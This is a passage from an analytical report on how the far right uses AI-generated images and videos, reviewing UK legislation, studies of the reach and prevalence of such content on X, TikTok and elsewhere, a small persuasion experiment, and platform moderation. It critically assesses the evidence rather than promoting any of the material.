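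The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, instead lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content, including terrorist content, and to place duties on companies that provide AI services. According to *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating those services. Its new offences for image generators cover tools that make child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. While the bill was in Parliament, Hall pointed out in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Round 2* (2026) that ministers' new power does not itself make it illegal to possess or pass on AI tools designed to create illegal content.

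The position on chatbots is less clear. *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, by the law firm RPC, explains that the House of Lords voted in March 2026 to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, although the government preferred regulation. Another firm, Wiggin, reports that the final Act contains such an offence, but Osborne Clarke's summary does not list one.

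Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they produce draft regulations first. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The new power covers only illegal content and the use of AI for serious crimes. A heroic portrait of an SS soldier may well be legal in Britain, and a picture of a Black Viking family certainly is, so the regulations could fail to cover much of what Dean counted.

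## How many people the images reach and how common they are

Dean counted what white supremacists posted but did not measure how many people saw it. Beatriz Buarque, who studies far-right politics at the London School of Economics, addressed audience in *The Weaponisation of AI* (2025), written for GNET. She examined one X account around the time of the British riots of summer 2024. The riots followed a knife attack in Southport on 29 July that killed three girls. After false claims about the attacker spread online, rioters targeted asylum seekers' accommodation and harassed people they took to be Muslim migrants.

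### One X account and its 39 AI images

The account had 532,800 followers in October 2024. Its owner is unknown, and Buarque withholds its name. Its blue checkmark, which X now sells by subscription, gives it greater prominence. Buarque chose it because it was one of the main accounts in what she calls a coordinated influence operation, with millions of impressions after the killings.

Buarque and a research assistant manually collected all 388 posts that the account made from 4 July to 4 August 2024, along with their views, likes, comments and shares. Working separately, they looked for posts that pictured the Great Replacement or the overlapping conspiracy theories of "white genocide", which alleges a deliberate extermination of white people, and "Eurabia", which alleges that Islam is gradually taking over Europe. Buarque found 152 such posts and the assistant found 153. Both counted 39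 AI-generated images among them, which averaged 1.14 million views.

Nearly equal totals do not show that the two coders picked the same posts. Two people who each marked about 39% of the posts at random would agree on roughly 52% of them. Buarque does not report how far the coders' actual agreement exceeded that level.

Buarque reads some of the images as instalments of a story. The first presents Muslim migrants as a sexual threat to white women, in dirty, disorderly surroundings. In the next two, the politicians Nigel Farage and Marine Le Pen go after migrants in Britain and France, which she takes as an attempt to solve the problem through party politics. A few days later the account posted a more violent set, in which Muslims appear as terrorists attacking Parliament and Notre-Dame, and a Black policeman suggests that the authorities are on their side. An avenger then appears, a gigantic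 blond Briton who resembles the Hulk. An image posted during the riots and set in Britain anticipates a final battle. In Buarque's reading, it invites viewers to finish the story themselves, and so legitimises violence.

This interpretation is persuasive when the images are viewed in sequence, but many viewers probably saw only one or two of them. The X account posted them over several weeks among hundreds of other posts, and X's default feed does not show posts in chronological order.

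### Whether AI made the posts travel further

The view figures show that AI images can reach a very large audience on X. Buarque writes that the figures prove "that GenAI-created visuals can significantly increase the virality potential" of content there, but they do not show whether AI increased the audience. The Insight gives no average for the account's other posts to compare them with.

Buarque (2026), in *The X factor*, an article for LSE, later reported that the AI posts drew nearly three times as many views on average as other content, and that one of them had 11 million views. The 39 images had about 44 million views between them, so that post accounts for a quarter of the total. Without it, the average falls to about 880,000, which is still more than twice the apparent average for other content.

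That gap is large, but AI is only one possible reason for it. All 39 images pictured a conspiracy theory, while most of the account's other posts did not. Buarque could have made a fairer comparison with the roughly 113 posts that pictured the same theories without AI. AI would be a more likely explanation if the 39 had clearly outperformed those posts, but neither article reports that comparison.

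Of the 32 days in the sample, 25 came before the Southport attack, so an average for the whole period doesn't measure what spread during the riots. The period also began on the day of the British general election and included the second round of the French election three days later, which may have drawn more views to the pictures of Farage and Le Pen. Buarque recorded the view counts in October, so they include views from long after the riots had ended. The total of 1.14 million also includes repeat views, so fewer than 1.14 million people saw the images.

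Much other content reached very large audiences that summer without an image generator, including claims that needed only a line of text. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported Amnesty International's estimate that posts with claims about the attacker, such as that he had arrived by boat, received 27 million impressions.

Buarque's LSE project also covered a second account, run by a British far-right party. She and Nick Lewis used statistical regression to compare each post's views with its likes, shares and comments. Posts that pictured racist conspiracy theories received roughly 30% more amplification than other content, which she attributes to X's recommendation system. This suggests that subject matter may explain some of the AI posts' advantage. It isn't evidence that X favours AI images, because the finding also covers photographs and ordinary videos.

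The regression also cannot show how X's recommendation system selected posts. For example, a shocking picture may hold the attention of people who would never like or share it. Outsiders have few ways to check. Full Fact's *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* points out that Britain's Online Safety Act does not provide for independent audits of recommendation systems. The EU's equivalent law does, to a limited extent.

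Buarque uses "AI" to mean both recommendation systems and image generators, so her claim that AI played a key role in the riots depends heavily on recommendation systems, for which she has better evidence. She also argues that the images helped inspire abuse, because rioters' chants about taking back the country expressed the same fantasies. But those chants are older than image generators, and she does not identify any rioter who had seen the images.

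### How common the images are

Buarque reports that about one post in ten contained an AI image of a conspiracy theory. In *Exploiting the Algorithm*, Sibley and Bowes found a much lower figure in a wider sample of the British far right. They counted AI posts by seven groups and individuals on X up to 9 May 2025, starting from 1 January where they could, and found 62 among 4,664 posts, or 1.3%. Britain First had the most, with 27 of 1,192. Tommy Robinson had 16 of 818, and one activist who harasses asylum seekers living in hotels had none.

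They concluded that these accounts were "not using GAI much". Three of the seven had also been in Allchorn's 2023 sample, which showed almost no sign of AI use, so this may be a modest increase, although Allchorn looked at Telegram. They also report that Grok is popular with the British extreme right, which is consistent with the low use they found if many supporters try it but the main accounts seldom post the results.

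The count has weaknesses. Most of the content had no AI label, and Sibley and Bowes classed some posts only as potentially AI-made. Robinson's posts went back only to 22 March. One of the two main spikes came from publicity for a rally. The other came when Britain First's leaders posted about using Grok as a chatbot, so some of the 62 posts may not be pictures in the usual sense. Even if Sibley and Bowes had missed two AI posts for every one they found, the share would still be only about 4%.

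For *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, an ISD report, Hiller and Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 883 AI posts from 92 accounts, dating from April 2023 to November 2024. This total doesn't show how common such posts are, because the analysts searched specifically for AI content and aimed for about 200 posts from each platform. They also measured how often the main accounts of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) used AI content between May and October 2024. It appeared in 23% of the party's posts on X, 19% on Instagram and 17% on Facebook.

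The AfD, a large party, used AI in about a fifth of its posts, while Britain First used it in about one in forty a few months later. Money and organisation are a likely reason for the difference. The AfD often works with Tannwald Media, an agency founded by a far-right activist. A party that is constantly campaigning needs a steady supply of illustrations, whereas the British activists who confront asylum seekers at hotels can film their own material.

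There is no usable rate for 4chan. The 66 AI images that Gaba and De Cristofaro found make up about 7% of their collection, but most of the collection came from X. The rest came from threads they describe as dedicated to AI-generated content, where one would expect a far higher share of AI images. Their detector kept only images it scored above 0.85 for being artificial, and it probably missed many AI images. The 66 images are also unique, while the full collection may include duplicates.

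### Why a small share can still have a large audience

Prevalence is the share of posts that contain AI images, measured separately from reach, the number of views those posts receive. If AI images make up a share p of an account's posts, and each draws r times as many views as the other posts, their share of the account's views is pr / (pr + 1 − p). By Buarque's figures, p is about 0.10 and r is nearly 3, so the images would have received about a quarter of the views. With the 1.3% that Sibley and Bowes found across seven accounts and the same r, they would have received about 4%. The second result is only an illustration, since nobody has measured r for those accounts.

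Reach depends at least as much on the account and the platform as on the number of images. In June 2026 Robinson posted the same message about a stabbing in Belfast on X and, a minute later, on Telegram. It had 7 million views on X and 20,000 on Telegram, according to *From posts to protests*, another ISD study (O'Connor, Manzi and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). At that rate, it would take 350 Telegram posts to match one on X. The specialist channels that Borgonovo and colleagues described could produce thousands of pictures and still have less reach than the single image with 11 million views.

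Robinson's message about Belfast also got far more views than an AI video he had reposted a year earlier. TRT World reported after a mass rally in September 2025 that the video, which imagines London in 2050, had passed half a million views on X. The comparison is rough because the posts are a year apart, but breaking news from a well-known account seems to matter more for reach than the use of AI.

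Most AI posts have far fewer than 1.14 million views. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas found that only six of the 103 TikTok videos in their dataset had more than 10,000 likes and 500 shares, and all six asked viewers to support the AfD to "save Germany". Two racist music videos that they describe in detail had little engagement. Three AI-generated female "influencers" rarely drew more than ten comments, some from people mocking the fakery. A collaboration with a far-right magazine did not help one of the influencers.

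A few popular posts can distort averages here too. On YouTube, two videos raised the average number of likes for two whole categories of content. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas did not compare AI posts with similar posts made without AI, so their study cannot show whether Buarque's claim about virality is correct.

### Signs of growth in 2026

O'Connor and colleagues call generative AI "a core tool for anti-migrant mobilisation". They studied the June 2026 unrest in Southampton, where a man had just been sentenced for murder, and in Belfast, after a stabbing. Their examples include eye-catching AI posters for protests that later became riots in Belfast, and an AI-edited picture that gave a police officer claws. Some of the worst examples involved chatbots instead of image generators. Grok wrongly identified a former police officer as one of the people who handcuffed the dying victim in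 Southampton. She told the BBC she had gone into hiding after threats.

These examples go beyond the hate memes of earlier years because a poster can give the time and place of a protest. However, ISD did not count the AI posts. Among other things, it counted posts on X calling for "remigration", the far-right term for mass deportation of non-white people, which rose from 76,000 mentions in 2024 to 435,000 in 2025. If anti-migrant posting as a whole rises nearly sixfold, the number of AI images could rise as much without making up a larger share of it. "Core tool" may be right for the organisers of these protests, but it is a judgement based on examples.

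In Germany, Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) describes AI content as "currently widespread". The organisation, which works on deradicalisation, discusses one far-right, one Islamist and one conspiracist Instagram account. The far-right account has 24,000 followers and portrays blond men and women as proud and migrants as threatening. Its pictures are believed to come from the head of Tannwald Media, the agency that the earlier ISD study linked to the AfD's material. This is good evidence that a known producer is still active, but weaker evidence that new producers have started.

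Videos of protests that never happened have also become more common. In September 2026, Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* reported many of them on TikTok. A German summary, Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*, reports that the cases came from six countries over four months and that some videos had more than 300,000 views. The videos typically show a flag-waving crowd with a vague cause, such as anger about "the state of the country", and a supposed reporter with a real broadcaster's microphone. Several German videos had captions supporting the AfD, but Euronews gave no evidence that any party made them.

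The motive may often be money. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) found a similar formula in fake British protests that July, including arrows pointing to the like and share buttons and requests for viewers to comment naming their city. An earlier investigation, Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), traced thousands of AI protest videos to people who wanted to sell accounts with many followers or earn money from TikTok's rewards programme. The videos covered Iran, Venezuela and support for Palestine, so their makers had little loyalty to the far right. The full investigation, Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), counted over 5,800 videos with over 89 million views, an average of about 15,000 each.

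Far-right use of AI has almost certainly grown since 2024, given that the tools are much better and cheaper and the material takes many new forms. No one knows by how much, because no one has repeated an earlier count on the same accounts. The seven accounts in Sibley and Bowes's sample would be an easy place to start.

### What viewers make of them

Views and likes are poor evidence of persuasion, since people may watch a video in disgust or like it because they already agree. An experiment can measure persuasion better by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing their reactions.

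The closest available example is a master's dissertation, *Nightcore in Hyperborea* (2025), submitted jointly to the University of Glasgow, Dublin City University and Charles University in Prague. It concerns memes about Hyperborea, a mythical northern land that white supremacists treat as the birthplace of the white race. The student recruited 113 adults, mainly through Reddit, and told them they would see a randomly chosen Instagram video, but showed them one of four versions of a Hyperborea meme made for the experiment. The music played at either 140 or 167 beats per minute, and the video showed either 37 or 60 pictures in about 35 seconds, with the same pictures in every version for roughly the first 24 seconds. Participants then rated their emotions and how interesting, funny, engaging or harmful they found the video.

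Neither the faster music nor the faster pictures had a clear effect on emotions or attitudes. People who heard the faster music reported more anxiety, but this effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for how harmful they thought the video was. Women reported feeling more anxious and less happy than men. Most participants did not recognise the video as harmful, although the student had deliberately made it ambiguous.

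The experiment had only about 28 people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also did not isolate the effect of AI, because all four versions mixed ChatGPT images with paintings or stock photographs. Every group saw propaganda, so the experiment could not show whether the memes changed anyone's views. A test of AI's contribution would need to show one group an AI image and another a conventional image with the same message, then measure their attitudes to migrants some time later.

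Realism may matter less than one would expect. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas noticed that when some users mocked the AI influencers, others replied that the message was what counted. Posts attacking migrants also often drew hateful comments, even when the images were obviously artificial. This is reason to doubt that better image quality alone will make propaganda more persuasive, though people who comment on such posts are hardly typical viewers.

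### X's rules and what X enforces

Two of X's rules could apply to the images in Buarque's study. The first covers media that is deceptively altered or shared and is likely to cause widespread confusion or serious harm. It fits poorly because nobody would mistake a picture of a giant resembling the Hulk for a news photograph. The second, which Buarque quotes, prohibits targeting people with repeated tropes or other content intended to "reinforce negative or harmful stereotypes about a protected category". Religion and race are protected categories, so a series of pictures showing Muslims as rapists and terrorists seems to clearly break this rule.

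Buarque argues that the images got past X's moderation and that X's own systems then amplified them. The 39 images in her sample clearly did get past moderation, since they were still online more than two months later. But she could only collect posts that were still up in October, so her sample excludes any posts X had already deleted and cannot show what share of such posts X removes. She also does not mention reporting any of the posts to X. Reporting them would have shown whether the company had missed them or had reviewed them and decided to leave them up.

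ISD did run such a test on other platforms, with Hiller and Maristany de las Casas reporting 192 posts to Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. By 16 December 2024 the companies had not removed, restricted or labelled any of them in response. Only TikTok replied, saying that the posts broke no rules. That may be true of some of them, since a flattering picture of a blond family is not hate speech. The test did not include X, but none of the X posts in the collection had been removed, and fewer than 1% had an AI label.

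X has relied heavily on Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. The think tank Demos examined posts about Southport for which users had drafted notes, and found that X displayed a note on fewer than 5% of them, according to The New World. In most cases, too few users from across the political spectrum had approved the note. Notes are also designed to correct false statements, so they don't suit images that make no factual claim, such as a picture of an angry giant. According to the Amnesty study reported by Dawn, enforcement was also weak because X laid off moderators and restored accounts it had banned for hate or harassment, including Robinson's, after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

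TikTok handled the videos of fake protests somewhat better. It labelled them as AI-generated, but it removed the ones Euronews had analysed, and the accounts behind them, only after journalists asked why the videos were still online. TikTok's rules ban misleading AI content on matters of public importance even when it is labelled.

Buarque wants platforms to switch off sharing for images that promote harmful stereotypes, and to put a "report" button beside the "like" button. Switching off sharing would limit an image's reach whichever generator made it, even a downloaded model that no company controls. X would still have to recognise the images first, and in 2024 it either failed to do that or chose not to act.
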